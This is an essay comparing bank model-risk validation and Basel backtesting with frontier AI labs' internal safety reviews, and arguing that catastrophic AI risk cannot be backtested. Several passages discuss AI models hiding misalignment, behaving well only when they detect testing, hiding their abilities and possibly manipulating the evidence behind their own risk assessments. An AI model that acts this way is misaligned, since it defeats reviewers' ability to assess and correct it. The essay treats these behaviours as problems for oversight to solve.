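# Where the Bank Model of Effective Challenge Breaks Down for Frontier AI Labs

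## Effective challenge in banks and internal safety review at AI labs

Effective challenge is a principle of US bank supervision. Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses, and a faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. Regulators therefore want people who did not build a model to criticise it, and want them to have the knowledge to find its weaknesses and the standing to get it changed.

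Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a related problem. Before a lab trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it, some of its employees examine the evidence that the model is safe enough. They ask, for example, whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon or might sabotage the company's own research. These internal safety reviewers do roughly the same job as a bank's validators, the employees or contractors who test models they did not build. Banks and their supervisors have fifteen years of experience with written guidance for that job, so the guidance is an obvious template for the labs. How well it fits depends on what it requires and on how the labs now review their own models.

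### Model risk and the three conditions

On 4 April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

Under this guidance, a model is a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One component takes in data and assumptions, another processes them, and a third reports the result in a form managers can use. For example, a bank that wants to know how many of its mortgage borrowers will default next year might feed their incomes, debts and payment histories into a statistical formula that gives each borrower a probability of default.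 The inputs may consist partly or wholly of expert judgement, but the output has to be a number.

Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on wrong model outputs or misuse correct ones. Outputs can be wrong because of errors such as poor data, an ill-chosen formula or a bug in the code. A sound model can also cause harm if a bank uses it for something it wasn't designed for, such as applying a mortgage formula to small-business loans. The risk grows with the model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the damage a failure would do. Banks also have to monitor the combined risk across models, because several that share a data source or an assumption can fail at the same time.

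The agencies' guiding principle for managing this risk is effective challenge, which they define as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and produce appropriate changes. A memo that nobody acts on falls short of this definition, even if its analysis is excellent. The agencies say effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

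Incentives come first because they determine whether anyone looks for a model's faults. They are stronger when the people who challenge a model work separately from those who build it, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. The Federal Reserve and OCC write that managers who use a model seldom question results that benefit them, and that they examine the parts that affect their own measured performance or pay and ignore the rest. These managers may also conclude that a model carries little risk because decisions based on it have turned out well so far. For validators, the agencies recommend tying pay and performance ratings directly to the quality of the validation and to how critical and unbiased it was.

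Competence means modelling skill and familiarity with the line of business that uses the model. A validator who lacks either has to rely on the developer's explanations, and the agencies warn that a developer is an important but not objective source of information, and should never be the only one. This failure is hard to see from outside because the paperwork is complete and the validator, not knowing where to look, reports few findings.

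Influence comes from explicit authority, from rank and reputation inside the bank, and from the support of senior managers. Without it, a validator can report a flaw and the bank will go on using the model as before. The agencies suggest checking for influence by looking for a pattern of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation.

The 2011 guidance is less strict about independence than its reputation suggests. The agencies treat independence as a means of getting the incentives right, and they want supervisors and banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. Separate reporting lines help, but developers and users may do some of the validation work themselves, as they are sometimes best placed to do it, provided that an independent party critically reviews the work and runs further tests. A lab whose safety assessments come from the people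 closest to the model can therefore still fit the template if someone with no stake in the result reviews those assessments afterwards.

### How validators test a model

Validation is the organised form that challenge takes in a bank, and it has three core elements.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators judge whether the model's design makes sense. They read the documentation and the evidence behind the chosen method and variables, compare the method with alternatives, and check whether the data represent the bank's own customers. They also run sensitivity tests. In the mortgage example, a validator might raise interest rates by half a percentage point and see how much the predicted default rate changes. If it triples, the formula is probably unstable. Validators can also vary several inputs at once to find unintended interactions, and try extreme values to find where the model stops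 working.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with those of other models or with outside data such as credit-bureau records. A close match is evidence in the model's favour, though the agencies caution against taking too much comfort from it. Banks should also track overrides, the cases in which a loan officer or trader sets aside the model's output and follows their own judgement. If the overrides keep doing better than the model, the model needs work.

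Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, which counts how often past forecasts were wrong and tests whether chance could explain that number.

The agencies foresaw that some models could not be fully validated. A bank may lack data, or the instrument it wants to price may trade too rarely to have an observable price. The bank should then pay even more attention to the model's limitations, tell senior managers about them, and compensate with other controls, such as limits on the model's use. A model with no track record can therefore still be used, under tighter conditions. Anyone who wants to extend the bank template to AI will rely heavily on this provision, but the agencies wrote it as an exception in a system where most of the important models can be checked against actual outcomes.

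If validation turns up significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has fixed them. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, it should reject the model. The bank's risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use themselves. They may grant temporary exceptions with deadlines and limits. The bank should validate each model before first use, in proportion to the risk, and review it at least once a year.

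The bank model separates the people who want to use a model from those who can stop its use and those who check that this control works. Business units own the models and answer for how they perform. Control staff measure the risk and manage validation. Internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works, including whether effective challenge actually takes place, and auditors who helped validate models should not take part in that assessment. The board of directors is ultimately responsible.

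### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that 2011 text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the phrase "effective challenge" and most of its meaning. Objective experts should still evaluate model risk and bring about changes, now explicitly throughout the model's life. Much of the other guidance became narrower or milder.

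| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in view | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Any method that turns data into quantitative estimates by applying theory | Complex methods only; simple arithmetic, rule-based software, generative AI and agentic AI are out of scope |
| Conditions for challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
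| Timing of review | Before first use, then at least yearly | Generally before first use; frequency varies with the model |
| Response to serious flaws | Restrict, suspend or reject the model | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Agencies speak of "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism |

The $30 billion threshold is flexible, and the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. Supervisors can no longer fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practice.

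The most telling change for AI labs is in a footnote, which excludes generative and agentic models from the model risk guidance. Generative models produce text, images or code, and agentic models carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Together they make up nearly everything a frontier lab sells. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies, the regulators with the longest experience of model risk, call these models novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to work out suitable controls from its own risk-management practice. This reason suggests that the agencies were unwilling to set fixed rules for a technology that is still changing, though the exclusion could also be read as an admission that the guidance does not fit such systems.

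In 2011 the agencies made incentives a separate condition of effective challenge and said they depended partly on pay and culture. The revised text has independence instead, with only a passing reference to conflicts of interest between reporting lines and none to pay. The agencies now also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, as long as it informs the people affected and sets suitable controls. A frontier lab racing its competitors would face similar pressure.

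The definition of model risk has also narrowed to adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, a subject the Federal Reserve removed from its examinations in June 2025. Even that broader definition was about harm to the bank. The agencies argued in 2011 that a bank should assess its models objectively because the bank as a whole ultimately bears the risk. This gives a bank a selfish reason to listen to its validators, but the argument is weaker for a lab, because most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would be people outside the company.

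Anyone who uses bank practice as a standard for AI labs therefore has to say which text they mean. People usually mean SR 11-7, which is more demanding and explains its conditions more fully, but SR 26-2 is the one that applies to banks today.

### How Anthropic reviews its own risk

Anthropic sets out its internal procedure step by step in its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them. The first version of this framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version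 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. It remains free to pause, and promises to delay in certain situations, for instance if it holds a clear lead over its competitors.

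Internal review under this policy focuses mainly on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models, along with any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports addressed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report must describe the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the protections in place, and the company's assessment of the remaining risk, and it must explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

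A Risk Report goes through these steps:

1. Subject experts inside the company carry out the assessments and draft the report.
2. The company asks for comprehensive internal feedback, with a focus on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It will usually consult trusted outsiders too. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report.
3. The report goes, together with the feedback, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release.
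4. After approval they promptly send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in how the company is governed.

The last two steps change if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other companies' models already create. The Board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. This rule makes sense because competitive pressure makes marginal risk the most tempting argument, and a company that relies on it has accepted that the absolute danger may be high.

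Judged by the conditions of 2011, the procedure does some things well. Objections go to the chief executive with the report, so he must receive them before signing, and the Board sees them afterwards. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance got the complete text. Now they get a version with minimal redactions, and at least 200 employees must get the complete text. Anthropic said it made the change because it needs to compartmentalise sensitive information as the company grows. That is reasonable, but it also reduces the number of colleagues who can check the most sensitive parts of the argument.

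Reviewers at Anthropic have less influence than control staff in the bank design. Control staff can restrict a model on their own authority, and a manager who wants the restriction lifted has to answer their findings. Nobody in Anthropic's feedback round can block anything, so reviewers can only try to persuade two people, one of whom runs the business. That may be enough while those two want to hear criticism, but the policy contains little that would compensate if they stopped wanting to.

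The Responsible Scaling Officer also holds several jobs that a bank would divide. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development and release decisions, oversees the resources for carrying it out, and receives reports of suspected violations. Anthropic has safeguards, but the same person still interprets the standard and applies it. Staff can send reports, anonymously or not, to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to a Board member, among others. An outside firm also reviews the company's procedural compliance about once a year.

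Timing also differs from the bank pattern. A bank normally validates a model before using it, whereas Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule and can release a model between two of them. A Risk Report therefore works more like a bank's periodic review than like the approval that comes before first use. The policy fills part of the gap by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Some decisions to use a model internally will still be discussed only in the next report, where the company must explain how it made them and whether they still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on review before internal deployment, so a check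 does exist at that stage.

The duty to look back has already produced a correction. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that in the August document Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters on exchanges with contractors and downgraded its own February verdict. A bank regulator would count the published downgrade as a good sign of influence, but would also ask why ongoing monitoring, which includes checking that controls run as designed, took so long to catch the gap.

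### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, staff first write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, a Safeguards Report must show that the protections are good enough. Models at the High level need those protections before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a standing committee of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides and may overrule the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

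Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it, and runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is close to one. Under the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model that reaches such a level needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate. That version also extended the review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities, which may pose a danger before any customer has access.

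OpenAI's arrangement is the closest to a bank's in that it has a named group whose job is to review. Anthropic gets feedback from whoever it chooses to ask. Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit that approval applies to an argument. None of the three frameworks gives the final decision to anyone outside the line of management, short of the board, and none ties reviewers' pay or career prospects to how critical they are. The 2026 bank guidance no longer includes that incentive either.

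### Reviewing an estimate and reviewing an argument

Review procedures at banks and AI labs can look alike on paper even though the things under review differ, and the shared word "model" obscures part of that difference. A bank uses its model to measure risk, whereas a lab's model is the source of the risk, which people assess in a Risk Report or safety case. That assessment is therefore the closer counterpart to the bank's mortgage formula. Its inputs are test results and observations, and its output is a reasoned conclusion for executives to use.

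Under the Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 definition, a qualitative safety assessment would usually not count as a model, because its output is not a number. In a footnote, the agencies place such approaches outside the guidance and add that banks should control them rigorously too, but give no details. Almost all internal safety review at AI labs falls into this category.

The August Risk Report shows the kind of argument a reviewer has to assess. Its core argument on misalignment has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the list of threats is sufficient. Four lines of evidence support the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier Anthropic models and the alignment assessment of the current models each make such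 misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong and an examination of how the current models were trained each make it "somewhat unlikely".

A reviewer has to check each piece of supporting evidence and then the step that combines them, which is harder than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model hides serious misalignment (odds of 1 to 4). The model passes two tests that a well-behaved model always passes and a misaligned one passes one time in five. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, a misaligned model passes both only one time in 25, so the odds fall to 1 to 100 and the probability to about 1%. Now suppose instead that a misaligned model passes exactly when it can tell it is being tested, and that a model that can tell in one test can also tell in the other. The second pass then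 adds no information, so the odds fall only to 1 to 20 and the probability to about 5%, roughly five times the risk in the first case despite identical test results.

Anthropic lists this kind of common cause among the limitations of its argument, noting that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Bank validators face the same general problem, and the 2011 guidance tells them to watch for models that share an assumption. They can often quantify the dependence from past losses, whereas a safety reviewer mostly has to use judgement.

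Bank models and general-purpose AI systems also differ in their intended use. A bank's developers start with a clear statement of purpose, and validators test the model against it. Using a model beyond its purpose is a recognised source of model risk, and the bank can forbid it. A general-purpose AI system has no single purpose to test against. Millions of people choose what to do with it, and the uses that worry reviewers most are those the developer never intended. Reviewers therefore have to assess claims of the form "nobody will be able to do this with it", which are much broader than "this formula predicts defaults among these borrowers".

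The standard can also shift. A bank is supposed to set its thresholds of acceptable error in advance. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a harm will not occur, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its threshold for automated research is still unsettled. The company can meet it, among other ways, by observing or expecting the rate of AI progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. A doubled rate would fit two years of that progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether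 the company has reached a threshold and also propose changes to its wording, which the Board has to approve.

Anthropic has been open about how much judgement is involved. When it ruled in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, Anthropic (2026) wrote that a confident ruling required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The documentation for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, says that the model does not meet the threshold and calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A validator would still struggle with them, because the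 company's determination was a forecast about models that do not yet exist. An earlier amendment to the prospectus warned that the company had not always noticed sharp accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic is also considering another revision of the policy.

Bank models also involve a lot of judgement, as the 2011 guidance says repeatedly, and evaluating a model's conceptual soundness means reviewing the argument for its method, variables and data. Some parts of a lab's case are ordinary measurements that a validator could check in the ordinary way, such as how often a monitoring system catches a planted violation. But a bank model produces a number for a known use, and that number can usually be compared with actual outcomes within a year or so. When a model relies heavily on expert opinion, the Federal Reserve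 and OCC rely on that comparison to find out whether the opinion was any good. For the gravest claims in a Risk Report, reviewers have little to go on besides the argument.

Unlike a mortgage formula, an AI model may be able to influence its own validation, a further complication with no real parallel in banking. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the assessment of its own risk, and Anthropic's policy anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind such assessments. Anthropic recommends that a developer at that stage carefully analyse whether much of its key evidence is suspect because the AI systems may have manipulated it. Bank regulators worry that a developer may be too fond of a model to judge it fairly, but a lab reviewer may also have to ask whether the model helped to write the evidence.

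## Why banks can backtest a model and AI labs cannot backtest catastrophic risk

A bank validator who thinks a model is wrong usually has less power than the people who built it and the managers who profit from it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes partly makes up for this. If the validator forecast more defaults than the developer did, and those defaults occur, senior managers can see who was right without weighing anyone's rank or reputation. Safety reviewers at AI labs can seldom settle disagreements this way, and they have never been able to do so for catastrophic harm, the subject of their most important claims.

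### A dispute over loan defaults

Suppose a bank has 10,000 similar loans and its model predicts that 2% of the borrowers will default within a year. A validator thinks the developer ignored the borrowers' other debts and estimates the rate at 2.6%. The model predicts 200 defaults, though the actual number will vary by chance. If every loan has the same probability p of defaulting, independently of the others, the number of defaults among n loans has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The standard deviation here is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = √196 = 14. If the developer is right, the total should fall between about 172 and 228 about 95% of the time.

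At the end of the year, the bank counts 260 defaults. That is more than four standard deviations above the forecast, and if the forecast were right, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 years. The count is more than 4,000 times as likely under the validator's 2.6% estimate as under the developer's 2%. A manager who had given the validator only a one in ten chance of being right should then be almost certain of it. If the bank had counted 205 defaults, the validator would have had to concede.

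The evidence is this strong partly because the bank has so many loans. With 500 loans, the same 30% overshoot would mean 13 defaults instead of the predicted 10. The standard deviation would be about 3, so the bank could not distinguish the overshoot from chance.

The developer can reply that defaults aren't independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. If the true default rate varies around 2% from year to year, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the standard deviation of the number of defaults rises from 14 to about 52, and 260 defaults is an ordinary bad year. The bank can check this explanation too. It has default records from earlier years and can see whether this year was also bad for other lenders. It can also run the model on past years that the developer didn't use to build it, which gives the validator some evidence before the model goes into use.

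### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks that trade securities compare forecasts with outcomes every day. Their models estimate value-at-risk, the loss that a set of trading positions should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's 99% one-day value-at-risk is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. A day when it does is called an exception.

The standard test for judging exceptions comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common rules. A supervisor counts a bank's exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 on average. With up to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and the supervisor does nothing. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone (amber in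 the current rules), and the supervisor asks for more information and can require more capital. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where it is almost certainly faulty and the supervisor may forbid its use.

The boundaries follow from the binomial formula. If a model covers 99% of days, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 independent days is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions this gives 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone by chance about 11% of the time.

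Now suppose the model covers only 98% of days, so that the bank exceeds its stated loss twice as often as it should. With 0.02 in place of 0.01, the same five probabilities are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%. They add up to 43.9%, so a supervisor would wave this faulty model through in almost half of all years. The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current version of the test, give the following picture:

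| True coverage | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors used a stricter cut-off and rejected every model with three or more exceptions, they would miss only 12% of the models with 98% coverage but would also reject 46% of the accurate ones. This is why the Committee uses zones instead of a single pass mark.

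The errors that backtesting misses are fairly small, though. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the 99th-percentile loss is about 1.14 times the 98th-percentile loss, so a model with 98% coverage understates the first by roughly an eighth. Larger errors show up quickly, and more data would help detect the smaller ones. Over 1,000 trading days, the Committee's method for setting the boundary would end the green zone at 14 exceptions, and a model with 98% coverage would fall in that zone only about 10% of the time.

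The Committee knew in 1996 that the test was weak and that it assumed each day was independent of the others. It adopted the test anyway because it thought a clear but imperfect rule was "preferable to a purely judgmental standard". Under the current rules, ten exceptions raise the multiplier on a bank's capital requirement from 1.50 to 2.00, regardless of the head of trading's opinion of the validators.

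### What a clean record proves about a catastrophe

The same mathematics shows how little a lab learns from a year without a catastrophe. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. If it never occurs, the largest p still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the largest plausible p is about 3/n.

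A bank that goes 250 days without an exception can say with 95% confidence that its exception rate is below about 1.2%. It can't quite rule out a rate of 1%, its target, because a model with that rate would go 250 days without an exception 8.1% of the time.

For a lab that wants to show that its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, the rule gives 3/n = 0.001, so it needs about 3,000 clean years. Five labs with identical risks could pool their records and finish in 600. A single lab with ten clean years could exclude only yearly risks above about 26%. (For so few trials the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

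Disagreements between reviewers last just as long. Suppose one reviewer puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, and a chief executive thinks each equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the more worried reviewer is right has dropped only from 50% to about 47.5%. One year of outcomes was enough to settle the loan dispute, even though the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of 1.3 rather than 100.

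Outcomes can refute a claim of safety much faster than they can support one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers commit to explicit limits on risk, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Attacks in two out of three years would be good evidence that a developer had broken this limit, because at a 10% yearly risk that would happen less than 3% of the time. Showing that the developer had kept within the limit would take about 29 years without an attack. For the worst harms, though, a refutation comes too late to be useful. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, says that no one can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, even though the purpose of these models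 is to prevent those outcomes.

Other industries also set limits that they could never confirm by waiting. Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. But airlines fly so many hours that even very rare failures appear in the record, and engineers can test an engine on the ground until it breaks.

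### Problems that waiting would not solve

The 3,000-year calculation assumes 3,000 trials of the same thing. Frontier labs replace their leading models within months, so any record on one model ends early, and the next model can do more. Trading banks have a similar problem because their positions change every day. The Basel test is still usable because supervisors are testing a method, and the bank applies the same method each day to whatever it then holds. A lab could likewise score its assessment method across successive models, at least for claims about frequent events. But it would have to keep the method and its definitions fixed for long enough, which Anthropic has not managed with its threshold for automated research.

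The world outside the lab changes too. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models represent one likely attack against one assumed defence, while attackers and defenders both change their practices from month to month. Attempts are also not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where criminals use their first 100 failures to design the next attempt. That run of failures would make an eventual success look less likely than it is.

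A lab's safeguards also change the outcome that its reviewers are trying to predict. Suppose reviewers conclude that a model would help novices make a weapon, the lab adds filters, and nobody detects an attack. The reviewers may have been wrong about the model, the filters may have worked, nobody may have tried, or an attack may be under way undetected. The lab can't tell from a clean record which of these happened, so it can't tell whether the filters are necessary or whether it could safely loosen them.

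Trading banks have a similar problem, because a bank's actual profit or loss on a given day reflects trades its staff made after the model produced its estimate. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to also calculate the profit or loss they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. They can do this because they know how market prices moved. No lab can calculate what attackers would have done if it had released the same model without filters. According to Jackson and colleagues, even the baseline is becoming hard to observe, because attackers are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't easily detect. Researchers may soon be able to estimate AI's contribution only by recruiting people for controlled studies.

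A lab can run thousands of tests in the time a bank takes to collect one day of trading results, but these may not make up for the shortage of outcomes, because a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. If it does, 3,000 clean test runs put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves in tests but not on how often it misbehaves elsewhere, and another 30,000 wouldn't help. Whether a borrower repays a loan, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether a validator is counting defaults. Touzet and colleagues expect risk modelling to become less reliable if models routinely hide their abilities, though they still think it is worth doing today.

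These problems are worst for the rarest and most severe harms. For lesser harms, labs have partial evidence from incidents and replays of past conversations.

### Operational risk, where banks had no outcomes either

Banks don't always have outcomes to test a model against, and the clearest example is operational risk, the risk of loss from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and similar trouble. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a large bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses. Under this method, called the Advanced Measurement Approach, the model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000, a confidence level of 99.9%.

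Banks commonly used what Touzet and colleagues call loss distribution approaches. They fitted one statistical distribution to the number of losses per year and another to the size of each loss, then combined the two. Under the rules, banks needed at least five years of their own loss data. They also used data on losses at other firms, scenarios written by their staff and indicators of how well their controls worked.

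A validator could check the data, the code and how well the distributions fitted, but not whether the final number was right. A bank would have to wait 2,500 years to see the 2.5 exceptions that an accurate model produces on average in the traffic-light test. The bank had to extrapolate from ordinary losses to enormous ones, and different extrapolations gave very different answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank suffers an average of one loss above $10 million a year. One model predicts that losses above x times $10 million occur x^−1.5 times a year, and a rival model predicts x^−1.2 times a year. Over ten years, the first predicts 0.9 losses above $50 million and the second 1.4, so validators could not tell from the bank's records for those years which model was right. Yet the loss to expect once in 1,000 years is $1 billion under the first model and about $3.2 billion under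 the second. A bank that prefers to hold less capital has an obvious reason to choose the first, and its validators have no recorded losses to cite against it.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the approach, citing its complexity and the difficulty of comparing results between banks. It finalized the decision in December 2017 and replaced the banks' own models with a standard formula that uses a bank's income and, in most versions, its past losses. National regulators have adopted the change on their own timetables.

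Banks have not always been able to check their models either. For about a decade, regulators let banks set capital for operational risk with models that nobody could backtest, and validation didn't fix them. Regulators eventually recognized that they couldn't verify the numbers and stopped letting banks rely on them. A similar response for AI would have labs apply fixed protections once a model reached some measurable level of ability, whatever the lab's own estimate of the risk. Regulators had an easier job with banks, because holding too much capital wastes only money, and operational losses, unlike a pandemic, can be made good with money.

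### What a validator can do when data are thin

In SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that outcomes analysis depends on available data, and that data limitations will affect how and how often a bank validates a model. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest that validators might benchmark against other models or use interpretability measures, which show what drives a model's output. They also recommend that users supplement a model's output with other analysis and information.

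Benchmarking would be the easiest of the bank validation methods for AI labs to copy. One lab could compare its risk estimate for a new model with another lab's estimate for a similar one, or with an outside assessor's. But the comparison is only as good as the other estimate. A bank can place some trust in a credit bureau's default forecasts because people have checked the bureau's past forecasts against actual defaults. Two labs that agree a risk is low may both be relying on the same published tests and the same small group of experts.

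Jackson and colleagues favour building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. They point to weather forecasting, where weighting models by skill gives better-calibrated forecasts than the raw set. Forecasters can measure skill because they can check their predictions against new weather every day. No one can yet weight models of AI catastrophe that way. Comparing these models can still be useful when they disagree, because the disagreement shows which assumptions matter and gives a reviewer something specific to ask about.

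A validator might use interpretability measures to see how much income or past debt contributed to a borrower's score in a credit model. For frontier AI, the corresponding research tries to work out what happens inside a system that developers train on data instead of designing part by part. Touzet and colleagues describe the results of this research as limited so far.

### Borrowing probabilistic methods for AI

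Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown without waiting for enough meltdowns to count. They break a meltdown into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump that doesn't start, for which they have records and tests. Then they combine the probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale.

Testing safeguards separately can require far less data than testing for the disaster itself. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the disaster happens one time in 1,000. About 30 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support the one-in-ten figure, so roughly 90 tests could replace 3,000 tests of the whole system. But the safeguards may not be independent, just as two tests may not be if a misaligned model can recognise both. If a single cause always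 makes all three safeguards fail together, the disaster happens one time in ten.

Most current AI risk models assume without good reason that their parameters are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the steps of an attack become easier together. Modelling these links explicitly is hard because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

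*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a six-step method. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, analysts choose representative scenarios and split each one into the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the size of the resulting harm. They set a baseline from historical data. Experts then use an AI system's scores on relevant tests to estimate a range for how much the system would change each number, and a simulation combines these ranges into a range for yearly damage.

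In an invented example, criminals attempt a certain attack 200 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $50 million of damage with each success, or $100 million a year. If experts estimate that AI raises the success rate to 2%, the estimated added damage is $100 million a year. If their estimates run from 1.2% to 4%, the added damage ranges from $20 million to $300 million, and that range comes entirely from judgement. Observed outcomes would narrow it slowly. At a 2% success rate, the criminals would succeed four times a year on average, but in about 24% of years they would succeed twice or less, and two successes is the average expected without AI.

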